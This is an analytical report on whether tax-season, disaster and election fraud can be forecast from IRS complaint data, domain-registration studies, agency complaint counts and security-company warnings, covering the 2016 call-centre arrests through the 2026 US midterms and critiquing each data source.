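From 2013, callers posing as IRS agents threatened Americans with arrest over taxes they did not owe. In October 2016, US prosecutors unsealed charges against 56 people and five call centres in India. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported that the fraud claimed more than 500 victims a week at its peak and 30 or fewer by early 2017 (TIGTA, 2017). BBB Scam Tracker, the source that Ma and colleagues later used, normally received about 200 tax-scam reports a week but received 11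 in the week after the raids and arrests, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

That eighteen-fold fall in mid-autumn is much larger than any seasonal change the Kaplan figures could support. Anyone who forecast the 2017 season by assuming it would repeat 2016 would have predicted far too many victims.

Reported calls fell less sharply than the number of victims. TIGTA had received 1.8 million reports of impersonation calls by the time it announced the charges, and 2.5 million by January 2020. Reports therefore averaged roughly 50,000 a month before the arrests and a little under 20,000 a month afterwards. By 2020, more than 15,800 people had reported paying over $80 million, or about $5,000 each. Fewer than one in 150 of those who reported a call had paid.

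TIGTA's recent reports to Congress can't be used to update this record because their investigations chapters give no separate count for impersonation. The chapter in TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists 2,537 complaints of all kinds for April to September 2025, and the chapter in TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 2,238 allegations for the following six months. Most of these concern the IRS's own employees. The reporting periods end on 31 March and 30 September, so even a separate count would split the filing season two weeks before the deadline. Testing for a yearly peak would require monthly figures from TIGTA.

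Something similar to the 2016 arrests happened with email phishing in spring 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that attacks using phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated scanners, fell from nearly 12 million in March to 2.2 million in June. Microsoft names the decline of Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals, as a significant factor, having disrupted the service in early March. Tycoon2FA accounted for only 41% of these phishing sites in March, so other causes must also have contributed. The end of tax season, which would produce the same pattern, may have been among them, but Microsoft does not break the figures down by lure.

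Emails in which a fraudster poses as a boss or colleague also peaked in April, at nearly 9 million, more than double the March figure. They fell by 62% in May. Microsoft thinks a few very large campaigns caused the spike. Without that explanation, a forecaster would probably have attributed it to tax season.

### Websites that appear months ahead

Registrations of themed domains may give earlier warning of tax fraud than they gave of pandemic fraud. *Tax Season 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point, found hundreds of new domains each month from September 2025 to February 2026 that contained tax-related words or the names of tax authorities. Registrations climbed from November, about five months before the deadline. Check Point classed one in 15 of these domains as malicious or suspicious, and the share rose to one in ten for domains registered in March.

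Its conclusion that criminals prepare months in advance is plausible but stronger than the data support. Honest tax preparers also set up websites before the season, and 14 in 15 domains were not flagged. With data from only one season, nobody can tell a yearly pattern from a general increase in registrations. The base rates of about 7% and 10% are higher than the 0.22% to 6% that researchers found for COVID-themed domains, perhaps partly because they include "suspicious" sites as well as malicious ones.

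Counts of fake sites vary widely too. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cited a security firm that found an average of 43 fake tax websites a day from September 2025 to mid-February 2026, or about 1,300 a month. Check Point's figures imply fewer than 70 a month (one in 15 of several hundred). The other firm may have counted fake pages on older or hacked domains, or sites without tax words in their names.

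A search for tax-related domains would have missed the largest campaign in Microsoft's account. The sender's domain dated from August 2025, and neither it nor the domain of the download page contained the word "tax" or the name of the IRS. The download page imitated a document service that accountants use. Proofpoint described an IRS-themed campaign on 5 February that used no specially registered download site, because the criminals put their file on an ordinary software-hosting service.

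Fraudsters may also use each tax site only briefly. Ma and colleagues classed a domain as disposable if it was new, lasted less than a year or no longer worked. Of their six groups, the one that includes IRS impersonation had the highest share of disposable domains. Web hosts may have removed some of those sites, so the figure doesn't prove that fraudsters planned to abandon them.

The lure may have been a better warning. The emails of 5 February offered a fake IRS program for viewing tax transcripts, and the much larger campaign that Microsoft saw five days later used the same pretext. If the two companies had shared information immediately, Microsoft's customers could have had up to five days' notice. Neither company says whether the same criminals were responsible.

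### The IRS warning about AI phone calls

The IRS published its annual list of tax scams, the "Dirty Dozen", on 5 March 2026, the same day as a national awareness event called Slam the Scam Day. *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026* (IRS, 2026) lists impersonation by email and text first and AI-enabled impersonation by phone second.

The IRS gave no count of AI calls. Its only figure for impersonation, listed under email and text, was more than 600 social media impostors in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Two weeks later, the IRS's *A deeper dive into the Dirty Dozen* (2026) repeated the phone warning without a number. Even a total for the phone entry would not have shown how many calls used AI, because the entry also covers robocalls and faked caller ID, which criminals used long before generative AI.

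Other evidence from the season is thin. *IRS warns of AI tax collection scams ahead of Tax Day* (Dunn and Leib, 2026) quoted an IRS spokesperson who said that scammers were using AI to sound more realistic. It also described an AI-generated call, intercepted by the call-blocking company Nomorobo, that offered a genuine form of IRS relief for people who cannot pay. This shows that such calls exist but not how common they are. *Tax scams are up this season compared to previous years* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC's consumer-protection bureau thought AI was "likely" increasing scam attempts. Baker says only that AI "might" explain the rise in workplace tax phishing, which followed a jump in AI-generated phishing of all kinds in December 2025.

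A company such as Nomorobo could sample its recordings of IRS-themed calls each month and estimate the share with synthetic voices. The IRS could then tell whether AI calls were rising with the season, rising all year, or still rare.

### What was predictable in 2025 and 2026

A forecaster could have predicted much of the 2026 season's fraud a year earlier. IRS impersonation would increase between January and mid-April, as it had in 2025. Criminals would also pose as employers, accountants and investment firms, because these send people tax documents. They would use email, texts, phone calls and social media, and some would target accountants, whose files hold many clients' data. Microsoft had reported fake tax documents that appeared to come from employers in the 2024 season, and it found them again in 2026.

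The specific pretexts were harder to foresee. In 2026 Microsoft found emails telling accountants that suspicious returns had been filed under their professional identification numbers, and others offering a tax form for cryptocurrency. In January, Check Point found fake IRS refund sites that promised improbably large sums. Baker also noticed a change in tone, with many messages to employees that were neutral and administrative, without the threats or urgency that security training often teaches people to look for.

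Some new pretexts follow from changes in the law. In early 2026, brokers had to report customers' cryptocurrency sales on a new tax form for the first time, so a forecaster reading the tax rules could have guessed that fraudsters would imitate the form. Reading the rules also produces wrong guesses. TIGTA warned in 2025 that a major new tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would require substantial changes before the 2026 season. The law was an obvious candidate for a lure, but none of the campaigns that Microsoft and Proofpoint described in detail used it. A list of likely pretexts can still help an agency prepare, as long as nobody treats it as complete.

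The Dirty Dozen is a poor guide to new lures. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Dirty Dozen adds new capital gains scheme for 2026* (2026), the list consisted mostly of familiar schemes. The only new entry, which replaced fuel tax credits, covers false claims for a credit on investment funds' capital gains. Like several others on the list, this scheme is mainly a way to cheat the IRS, and the entry doesn't describe a message that ordinary taxpayers should expect to receive.

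The size of the surge may also depend on the IRS's staffing and backlog. Before the 2026 season, TIGTA reported that staffing had fallen back to its October 2021 level, while the backlog of amended returns and letters from taxpayers had grown significantly. People still waiting for an answer have more reason to believe a message about their case, much as those awaiting relief payments did in 2020. Nobody has measured whether a larger backlog leads to more victims, but forecasters could find out its size in advance.

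### Student loans and other deadlines

If deadlines cause the surge, other deadlines should produce smaller surges. About 10% of Americans use the extended filing deadline of 15 October, according to Baker, who advised employers to prepare for a second wave. Ma and colleagues collected data covering that date in both 2024 and 2025 but mention only the spring peak. An autumn rise may have been too small to notice.

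Ma and colleagues found a different seasonal pattern in student-loan scams, which increased from July to September 2025. They link the increase to the start of the school year, when students and parents are thinking about money. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one summer, and a change in loan rules or repayment dates could produce the same rise. Their data also cover the summer of 2024, so they could check whether reports rose then too. Until someone does, the student-loan season is a weaker basis for a forecast than the tax season.

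Evidence from other countries is limited to examples. In February 2026, Check Point found a malicious email, sent to a Spanish company, that appeared to come from Spain's tax agency. Proofpoint found fake tax-authority emails in Japan in early February and early March, shortly before and during the country's filing season, which ends in mid-March. These examples fit the idea that fraudsters follow local calendars, but neither company gives monthly counts for those countries.

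Proofpoint also describes a group that has used a US tax form for foreign investors as a lure in dozens of campaigns since June 2025. It most often targets people in Canada, Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan. The group poses as investment companies in emails that ask customers to update the form. This request can seem plausible in any month, so a calendar of national tax deadlines would not predict these campaigns.

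## Hurricanes, floods and wildfires

Forecasters know the date of a tax deadline a year ahead, but they get only a few days' warning of a hurricane and may get almost none of a flash flood. Most published evidence on fraud after disasters comes from security companies, which can within hours count new web addresses that mention the disaster, and from government agencies, which count complaints that arrive over months or years. Neither count measures fraud well, and the two rarely cover the same disaster.

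### 213 million new domains

The largest study of this kind comes from researchers at Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, and Malware Patrol, which collects data on malicious websites. In *Predicting Cyber Fraud Through Real-World Events*, Stemler and Fetterman describe how the team searched more than 213 million domain registrations from 2023 to mid-2025 for signs that criminals register websites in response to the news.

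The team listed major news events from January 2023 to August 2025 and kept those that gave criminals a clear chance to make money. The three categories were cryptocurrency, other financial news and natural disasters. The disaster list covered hurricanes, wildfires, tornado outbreaks, floods and severe storms, and each event had its own time window. The researchers then used keyword rules to pick out the domains in each category, plotted registrations over time, and marked the periods when the count went outside a moving band around its usual level. They compared these peaks with the list of events.

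Disaster-themed domains were the smallest category, averaging 313 a day, or roughly one in every 700 new domains, but they had the sharpest short-term swings. Registrations were highest in January 2025, when the Palisades fire burned in Los Angeles County. Within hours of the first evacuation alerts on 7 January, the team saw a surge in domains that mentioned the fire, the city or relief work. Some imitated relief organisations and donation portals. Others promoted cryptocurrency tokens for "wildfire relief", and several batches led to identical pages that collected email addresses for later phishing.

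The team also split the domain names into words, dropped common ones such as "the", and counted the rest by month. They weighted the counts with TF-IDF, a standard formula that multiplies a word's frequency in one month by a measure of how few months contain it. This measure is usually the logarithm of the total number of months divided by the number of months in which the word appears. Over 32 months, a word that appears in every month gets log(32/32), or zero, however common it is, while a word that appears in only one month gets log(32), about 3.5. Another technique, t-SNE, placed the months on a two-dimensional map, with months that had similar vocabularies close together. A large distance between consecutive months suggests that the themes changed.

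The words in newly registered domain names changed abruptly between December 2024 and January 2025. "Wildfire", "firestorm", "rebuild", "disaster" and "la" became dominant, and "supplies" and "emergency" rose sharply. This is good evidence that people who register domains follow the news closely. It gives no early warning, however, because the analysis covers whole months and could not have confirmed the change until February, weeks after the fires began on 7 January. A daily version might help email providers adjust their filters to new lures, for example if new names shifted from "donate" to "claims".

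### A prediction made in hindsight

Stemler and Fetterman did not test their claim that their patterns let them "predict attacker activity long before associated fraud becomes visible". They matched peaks to events after both had happened, and did not forecast any peak. They also do not report how many events on the list had no peak, or how many peaks had no event, so nobody can calculate the precision or recall of a forecast that fraudulent domains will follow a disaster.

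Matching peaks to events in hindsight is less of a problem for wildfires than for financial news. Fires as large as the Palisades fire are rare, so a peak within hours of the evacuation alerts is unlikely to be a coincidence. Stemler and Fetterman attribute a March 2024 peak in finance-themed domains mainly to months of news about rising insurance costs, but they also mention tax-season fraud. Because financial news is constant, they could have found an explanation for almost any peak.

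The study also has no data on victims, payments or complaints, so it cannot establish a lead time between the domain registrations and the fraud. It does show that the evacuation alerts came before the registrations, so a bank that followed the emergency services would have known about the fire earlier than one that watched for new domains.

The share of disaster domains that the team classed as fraudulent also gives little reason to think that a surge in these domains is a surge in fraud.

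| Domains | Share classed as fraudulent | Compared with all new domains |
|---|---|---|
| All new domains | 23.10% | – |
| Cryptocurrency | 26.86% | 16% higher |
| Natural disasters | 24.26% | 5% higher |
| Other financial | 23.69% | 3% higher |

On an average day, the team would have classed about 76 of the 313 disaster-themed domains as fraudulent, compared with about 72 of any 313 new domains. The number of disaster domains changed sharply around events, but the fraudulent share over the whole period was barely above the background rate. Stemler and Fetterman don't give the share for January 2025 alone, and it may have been higher during the fire. Unless it was much higher, blocking every wildfire-themed domain would have been hardly more accurate than blocking new domains at random.

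Even the background rate of 23% is almost certainly too high. Stemler and Fetterman classed a domain as fraudulent if its IP address had a history of malware or of systems that criminals use to control infected computers. Hosting companies often put many unrelated websites on one IP address, so one malicious site can cause the others to be classed as fraudulent. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their rates. Most studies of pandemic-themed domains found rates of about 6% or less. The measure can also miss fraud, because a fake donation page that only takes card payments doesn't need to host malware.

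Registrations of disaster-related domains peaked briefly, while registrations of cryptocurrency domains jumped in March 2024, when the price of Bitcoin passed its previous record, and stayed high well into 2025. A company that watches domains would need to increase its monitoring for days or weeks after a fire, but for a year or more after a cryptocurrency boom.

### Texas, Florida and the Carolinas

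Flash floods struck central Texas on 4 July 2025. BforeAI's *2025 Texas Flooding Crisis Scams* (2025) reported more than 70 suspicious or malicious domains within ten days. BforeAI sells early detection of malicious websites, so it benefits from finding many. Only 13 of the domains were registered in the week when the floods became news. The company says only that another 46 had been updated since January. Elsewhere the same advisory gives a total of 45 suspicious domains, so the totals are approximate. If the first figures are right, fewer than one in five of the suspicious domains were new, and monitoring new registrations would have missed most of them. Pandemic-themed phishing often used older domains too.

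Some of the Texas domains may not have been fraudulent. BforeAI's list included shops selling flood-relief T-shirts with no verifiable link to a charity, and sites whose names offered legal help with flood claims. Some of these could have been tasteless but legal businesses. Fewer than 10% of the domains were on blocklists, which could mean the blocklists were slow or many of the sites were harmless. One of the suspicious pages used a free hosting service that gives each customer an address under its own domain, so it would never have appeared in a list of new registrations.

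Hurricane Helene hit Florida on 26 September 2024, and Milton followed on 9 October. As Milton approached, BforeAI's Abu Qureshi told The Record (*FTC, CISA warn of hurricane-related scams as Milton nears Florida*) that the company had found domains, mostly about claims for Helene victims, that appeared to have been set up for later misuse. It had detected no malicious activity on them but disrupted them as a precaution. This may have prevented fraud, but it also means nobody will know how many of the domains would have been used for it. BforeAI could test its judgement by checking, a month later, how owners had used the domains it flagged but failed to take down.

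Hurricane Florence is the clearest example of domain registrations rising before landfall. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares information on cyber threats with US state and local governments, saw an increase in domains probably related to the storm from 6 to 11 September 2018, before Florence reached North Carolina on 14 September. The newest names contained words such as "claims", "compensation", "lawyers", "relief" and "funds", according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Expected to Leverage Major Storms for Fraud* (2018). The advisory warned that these words could indicate scams but gave no count of fraudulent sites, and law firms and charities would choose the same words.

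The increase began about eight days before landfall, when forecasters were already tracking the storm, so the registrations again followed public information. Because the World Meteorological Organization publishes lists of Atlantic storm names years in advance, a security team could write keyword rules for every listed name before the season starts. The rules would have to combine the storm's name with a word such as "claims", since Florence is also a city and a first name. Nobody can do this for wildfires, which usually take their names from a nearby place after they start.

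### Were people easier to deceive after Harvey?

Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Plumb the Depths of Hurricane Harvey's Floods*, the security company SurfWatch Labs found criminals using Harvey-themed domains for phishing emails and fake crowdfunding pages, and to support appeals by phone and in person. Verma, Crane and Gnawali (2018) studied the people who received such messages in *Phishing During and After Disaster*. They emailed a survey to University of Houston staff and students, and 319 people answered in November and December 2017.

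Of the respondents, 63% had received no spam about the hurricane. About 7% had received some during the storm and 24% afterwards, so fraudsters seem to have exploited the recovery more than the storm. Twenty people (6.3%) admitted clicking on a link or opening an attachment that they would normally have left alone. They included 10 of the 99 people who had received hurricane spam during or after the storm, and 10 of the 204 who had received none or had received it only beforehand.

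Verma and colleagues describe this difference, 10.1% against 4.9%, as significant (p < 0.044). They used a one-tailed test, which assumes that hurricane spam could only have made people click more. The more common two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. They also did not ask what people had clicked on. Some may have opened a genuine message from an insurer or from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which distributes disaster aid.

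The respondents were also not typical disaster victims. Only 34 said that Harvey had affected them badly or that they had lost everything, and such people have the most reason to believe an offer of help. Half of those who clicked had received no hurricane spam during or after the storm. If they fell for ordinary phishing, as Verma and colleagues suggest, a forecast limited to hurricane lures would have missed them, just as one limited to pandemic lures would have missed victims of ordinary phishing in 2020.

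Filter logs could have shown whether the number of attempts rose. Verma and colleagues asked the IT departments of several universities and colleges in the affected area, but only two replied, and neither had the time or resources to help.

### What the complaint counts include

From 2005 to 2026, the main US record of disaster fraud came from the National Center for Disaster Fraud, which the Justice Department set up after Hurricane Katrina. The center took complaints by phone and online and recorded which disaster each one concerned. Insurance Journal (2016) reported its early totals, and *Disaster Assistance Scams*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), breaks down the figures for 2023 and 2024. The FBI publishes separate figures in *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025) and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

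| Source | Period | What it counted | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Journal | 2005 to October 2016 | All complaints to the centre, from more than 40 disasters | Over 68,000 |
| Insurance Journal | August to 7 October 2016 | Complaints to the centre about the Louisiana floods | Over 1,200 |
| GAO | 2023 and 2024 | Complaints that the centre referred to other agencies, in five categories | 2,508, with some counted twice |
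| FBI notice | 2024 | Fake charities, crowdfunding and disaster-relief campaigns | Over 4,500 |
| FBI annual report | 2025 | Charity fraud of all kinds | 662 |

Many of these complaints do not concern event-themed fraud. The Louisiana complaints typically alleged that residents had obtained federal aid dishonestly, that contractors had cheated homeowners, or that other scammers had targeted victims. In GAO's breakdown, 2,167 of the 2,508 complaints concerned identity theft, in which the thief may have obtained a survivor's details by posing as a relief worker or bought them after a data breach. The other four categories totaled 341 complaints over two years that included both Helene and Milton: contractor or home-repair scams (120), insurance scams (90), government impersonation (68) and charity scams (63).

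The true number must be far higher. GAO cites a Census Bureau survey from summer 2024, which estimated that 1.9 to 2.7 million adults had encountered a possible scam within a month of a disaster that displaced them, or 62% to 77% of all adults displaced by disasters in the previous year. Only 6.5% of the households invited took part, and people who reported a "possible scam offer" may not have lost any money. But even a tenth of the estimate would be about 75 times the number of referred complaints.

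In the FBI's figures, complaints fall from over 4,500 in 2024 to 662 in 2025, and losses from about $96 million to $7.9 million. The drop more likely reflects a difference in what the FBI counted than a near disappearance of disaster fraud. The 2024 figure includes crowdfunding and relief campaigns, and the annual report marks charity fraud as a category that the FBI did not capture in 2023 or 2024. The 662 complaints also involved an average loss of about $12,000, which is more than most people donate to a disaster appeal, so the total probably misses most donors who lost small amounts.

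GAO found that data from agencies that take general consumer complaints, including the FTC and the FBI, do not usually show whether a scam was related to disaster assistance.

Even the disaster-fraud centre's total number of complaints is uncertain. The Justice Department's *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026) says that the centre processed more than a million, while the department's *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud* gives over 220,000, which may be out of date. Either total would be a large increase on the 2016 figure of 68,000, and complaints about pandemic relief probably account for much of the increase.

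The department closed the centre on 31 March 2026, saving more than $600,000 a year. It argued that many agencies now have their own hotlines and that better data analysis helps investigators find large frauds. That may be true for prosecutions, but forecasters have lost the main national record linking each complaint to a disaster. Monthly totals for each disaster could have shown how quickly complaints rose, when they peaked and how long they kept coming in. GAO's published breakdown combines two years and all disasters, so it shows none of this.

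### Contractors at the door

Much disaster fraud never involves a website, so a count of domains would miss it. According to GAO, scammers reach survivors by phone, text, post and email, and by knocking on doors. Stephen Kowski, of the email-security company SlashNext, told The Record that his family near Tampa was receiving fraudulent calls after Helene, and that many of the offenders worked in person as looters or unlicensed contractors. CBS News' *Hurricane fraud is on the rise, feds warn. Beware these scams* reported a Justice Department warning about solicitations by flyer and door-to-door collection.

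Contractor fraud also happens long after a disaster. Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. GAO describes one man or business in Sarasota County that signed more than 38 repair contracts between January and April 2023 and took over $100,000 in deposits without starting the work. In January 2024, over a year after the storm, another scammer posed as a licensed contractor on social media and took more than $100,000 from seven people. A state emergency office told GAO that repairs after a fire can take two to three years, so this kind of fraud can continue for longer after fires than after floods.

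The best evidence on timing comes from prosecutions. Aguirre and Lane's *Fraud in disaster* examined 275 criminal cases that followed Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Arrests came an average of 49 months after the disaster, and most came between 20 and 60 months after. Some fraud occurred within weeks, but cases with later arrests tended to involve more money.

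This doesn't prove that costlier frauds happen later, because Aguirre and Lane had dates of arrest, not dates of the crimes, and large frauds probably take longer to investigate. The link between cost and timing was also weak compared with other factors, such as whether FEMA was the victim. Many of these cases were frauds against FEMA or BP's compensation scheme, so they are weak evidence about frauds against survivors. Still, along with the Florida cases, they suggest that the brief peak in domain registrations marks the start of the fraud and is little help in predicting when it will end.

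Fake charities can also operate without their own domain. For *Pirates of Charity*, Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) collected 151,966 accounts from five social media platforms between March and May 2024 by searching for donation appeals. They identified 832 as scams because the accounts asked for donations and listed a web link, email address or phone number that fraud-checking services rated high-risk. Fewer than half of these (369) had a suspicious web link, and the rest were identified by an email address or phone number.

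The researchers chose strict criteria, so 832 is probably an underestimate. Their search terms included cancer, animals and Christmas as well as earthquakes and firefighters, and they did not compare a disaster with an ordinary period, so the study can't provide a surge ratio. It does show where else to look after a disaster, and a platform or payment company could repeat the searches before and after the next hurricane.

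### AI-made appeals

Official warnings about AI in disaster fraud are much more common than evidence of it. During the Los Angeles fires, the FBI said only that AI "may be used" to make a fraud or impersonation seem legitimate. GAO's *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026) says that text messages, social media and AI have helped make scams more frequent and harder to detect, but it gives no figures. GAO's full report, published the same day, says that nobody knows how common disaster-assistance scams are, so nobody can say how far AI has increased them.

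In the report's one specific example, a state attorney general's office told GAO that overseas scammers had copied the state's emergency website. Some of the fake pages showed an AI-generated image of the US Vice President and a donation link. The office had the sites taken down and did not know whether anyone had given money. GAO attributed only the image to AI, and scammers were copying official websites long before they could generate images.

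The only count of AI-enabled disaster fraud is indirect. Of the 662 charity complaints that the FBI received in 2025, 19 mentioned AI, with losses of $531,455. That is 2.9% of charity complaints, compared with 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Nineteen cases are too few to conclude that AI is more common in charity fraud, and some may not have involved a disaster. The real share is probably higher, because donors can report AI only if they notice it.

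### Days of notice, or none

The amount of warning differs greatly between hurricanes and other disasters.

| Disaster | Notice before it struck | Earliest themed domains reported | Fraud warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, 2018 | Days, from storm forecasts | From 6 September, eight days before landfall | By 13 September, before landfall |
| Milton, 2024 | Days, from storm forecasts | Domains for Helene victims already existed | FTC and cybersecurity agency, in the days before landfall |
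| Palisades fire, 2025 | Forecasts of dangerous fire weather, but not of this fire | Within hours of the evacuation alerts | FBI notice on 16 January, nine days after the fire began |
| Texas floods, 2025 | Hours | 13 new domains within a week | FBI notice on 9 July, five days after the floods |

Agencies had time to warn people before Hurricane Milton. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its alert on 8 October 2024, the day before landfall, and the FTC, the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a joint warning as the country prepared for the storm. They could reuse what they had learned from Helene two weeks earlier. After the Texas floods, fraudsters had five days to collect donations before the FBI (2025) issued its warning. Other agencies may have warned people sooner after the floods and the fires, but none could have warned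 them about the specific disaster before it happened.

Forecasters predict dangerous fire weather and heavy rain, sometimes days ahead. Most of these alerts aren't followed by a disaster, so an agency that warned about fake charities every time would be wrong far more often than right, and people might learn to ignore it. The first large evacuation order is probably a better trigger. It comes too late to warn people before the first fake donation page appears, but a prepared agency could respond within hours instead of days.

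Forecasters have more time to prepare for the kinds of fraud that come later, even when the disaster came without warning. Criminals can't collect federal aid in a survivor's name until the government offers it, and fake FEMA inspectors are more convincing once people expect real ones. Federal aid usually follows a presidential disaster declaration, which is public and names the affected counties, so forecasters can use its date and list of counties to predict aid-related fraud. Contractor fraud comes later still, when insurers have paid out and homeowners are looking for builders. After the Texas floods, a forecaster had no time to prepare for fake donation pages, but had at least a short time before fake aid offers and probably weeks before the worst of the repair fraud.

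The researchers could use the Cisco and Malware Patrol data to test such forecasts. They could use the disasters of 2023 and 2024 to set a rule, such as how many themed domains to expect within three days of an evacuation order of a given size. They could then apply the rule to every evacuation in 2025, including those that produced no peak, and compare it with a baseline forecast that next week will look like this one. This would show whether an evacuation order predicts domain registrations. To find out whether it predicts fraud, they would also need dated reports of stopped payments or victims from the same places.

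## Elections: 2024 and the 2026 US midterms

Like tax season, a US general election has a known date. Between June and October 2026, security companies and the FBI published warnings about the midterm elections of 3 November. Unofficial shops using candidates' names and phishing messages imitating election offices did appear. But by early December, nobody appears to have published data on how much voters and donors lost, or on whether election-themed fraud rose above its usual level.

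### Taking money and swaying votes

Election-themed fraud steals money, or personal data that criminals can turn into money. Political deception tries to change how people vote, whether they vote, or what they believe. Both may use cloned voices, false senders or copied websites, so a count of cloned voices or copied websites will probably include both.

The best-known AI deception of the 2024 election was an attempt to keep people from voting. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, as many as 25,000 residents received an automated call imitating President Biden's voice, according to AARP's *4 Common Election Scams to Avoid This Year* (2026). The AI-generated voice urged them not to vote. The call didn't take money from anyone, so banks had no unusual activity to detect.

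The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone services, responded to this political deception in February with a ruling that made voice cloning in common robocall scams illegal. AARP also lists robocalls among common election scams, along with fake registration pages and donation requests. Grouping political robocalls with scams makes sense in advice to consumers, who should hang up either way, but an analyst who did so would overstate the number of fraud attempts by up to 25,000.

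The gap between the two was much wider in 2026, when campaigns themselves bought AI-made advertising in bulk. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns and their allies generated or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies no more than about $62,000 in 2024. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI.

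Some of these ads were deceptive. In Georgia, Mike Collins's Senate campaign released a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of Senator Jon Ossoff mocking farmers, which he had never done. But the $187 million is what campaigns spent to reach voters, not money that voters lost, and it includes ads that openly used AI for a harmless image.

Other political deceptions impersonate trusted sources, as phishing does, but don't go on to steal money or login details. *The Texas trans advocacy texts and mailers were fake* (Osibamowo, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Texans received texts and pamphlets in the name of a transgender advocacy group that had not sent them. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copied the websites of Reuters, The Washington Post and Fox News at look-alike addresses. A tally of suspicious domains counts a copied news site the same as a fake donation page.

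Impostors also use AI to pose as officials when no election is near. The FBI warned that since April 2025 people posing as senior US officials had sent texts and AI-generated voice messages to gain access to personal accounts. That campaign started five months after one national election and 19 months before the next. If similar messages had arrived in October 2026, many people would have assumed they were linked to the midterms.

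### Two months of domain counts

The security company Check Point issued the first of the main warnings, which PBS News reported on 1 June. In *2026 U.S. Midterm Election Threat Outlook*, Hess (2026) counted new domains containing the words "election" and "vote" in two periods.

| Word in the name | January (31 days) | 13 April to 14 May (32 days) | Change in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "election" | About 1,300 | About 1,140 | Down 15% |
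| "vote" | About 2,957 | About 4,010 | Up 31% |

In its own summary, Check Point (2026) concluded that the volume was increasing as November approached. Combined registrations for the two words did rise, from about 137 names a day to 161, but the count for one word fell while the other rose. Two periods also cannot show how much these counts vary in an ordinary year. If "vote" registrations often change by a third from one month to the next, the rise is not evidence of an election-related surge.

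A rise in spring also has innocent explanations. Many states hold primaries between March and June, so campaigns, clubs and election offices need websites then. The same weeks of 2022, the previous midterm year, would have been a fairer comparison than January.

The counts may also include names unrelated to political elections. "Election" appears inside "selection" and "vote" inside "devoted", and Hess does not say whether the counts exclude such names. Even names that use "vote" as a word may refer to contests for singers, school mascots or local restaurants.

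The counts also don't adjust for changes in the total number of registrations. WhoisXML API, a company that sells data on internet domains, analysed more than 30 million domains registered from April to June, according to CircleID's *Global Domain Activity Trends Seen in Q2 2026* (2026). That is about 330,000 a day, so roughly one new domain in 2,000 contained either of Check Point's words. Without the matching total for January, nobody can tell whether registrations of election-related domains grew faster than registrations overall. Monthly counts through October, compared with the same months of 2022 and 2025, would have made the claim testable.

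Hess acknowledges that registrations alone do not establish malicious intent. The company's summary still compares them with tax-season domains, one in ten of which it had flagged in March as malicious or suspicious, but it published no such share for election domains. Even a share of one in ten would have been unremarkable, since Interisle (2026), a consulting group, found that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025.

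Hess also found about 9,500 leaked logins for ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, and 6,500 for WinRed, its Republican counterpart. A criminal could use one to take over a donor's account. Check Point told Landers (2026, *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*) that the logins came from malware on users' own computers, which collects passwords saved in the browser. Nobody had broken into ActBlue, and PBS News updated its story to make that clear. This kind of malware runs all year, so the totals are weak evidence of interest in the election unless someone compares them with an ordinary month.

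### Campaign-style names and a few dozen shops

A larger count by WhoisXML API found 62,081 domains with election-related names created since September 2025, of which 13,645 had names resembling those of campaign sites, according to Fox News' *Don't let fake election websites fool you before 2026 midterms* (2026). Nearly half of the campaign-style names used a pattern such as a candidate's name followed by "for" and an office or a state. Texas had the most, with 537.

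Real campaigns choose their names the same way. In 2026, Americans voted for all 435 House seats, about a third of the Senate, 36 governors and roughly 6,000 state legislators, and many races had several candidates in each party's primary. Honest campaigns could plausibly account for most of the 13,645. Some also register more than one address. Ossoff's campaign, for example, owns one with a common misspelling of his first name so that nobody else can use it.

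Speculators also buy election domains. In 2024, someone sold a domain that combined the names of Harris and Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice president, for $15,000. The profit margin was 99.94%, which implies the domain cost about $9 (CircleID's *Hunting for U.S. Presidential Election-Related Domain Threats in the DNS* (2024)). In 2016, the same seller had sold a domain that combined the names Clinton and Kaine, and the buyer used it to publish anti-Clinton news. Both domains would appear in any count of election domains, although neither sale defrauded donors.

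WhoisXML API also found that 90% of the domains in its study hid the owner's identity and that 88% were registered for one year. Honest owners hide their home addresses and choose the cheapest term too. These features help identify fraud only if they are rarer among honest sites, and the published figures don't include a comparison group.

The better evidence comes from working shops. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Donor beware* (2026) reported that WhoisXML API had confirmed 12 live shops imitating campaigns. They sold T-shirts and yard signs, and some let customers add a "donation" of up to $1,000. One in the name of Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic candidate for governor of Georgia, came from an address in Vietnam shared with 30 other domains. Her campaign and Ossoff's said they were trying to get the fake sites in their names removed.

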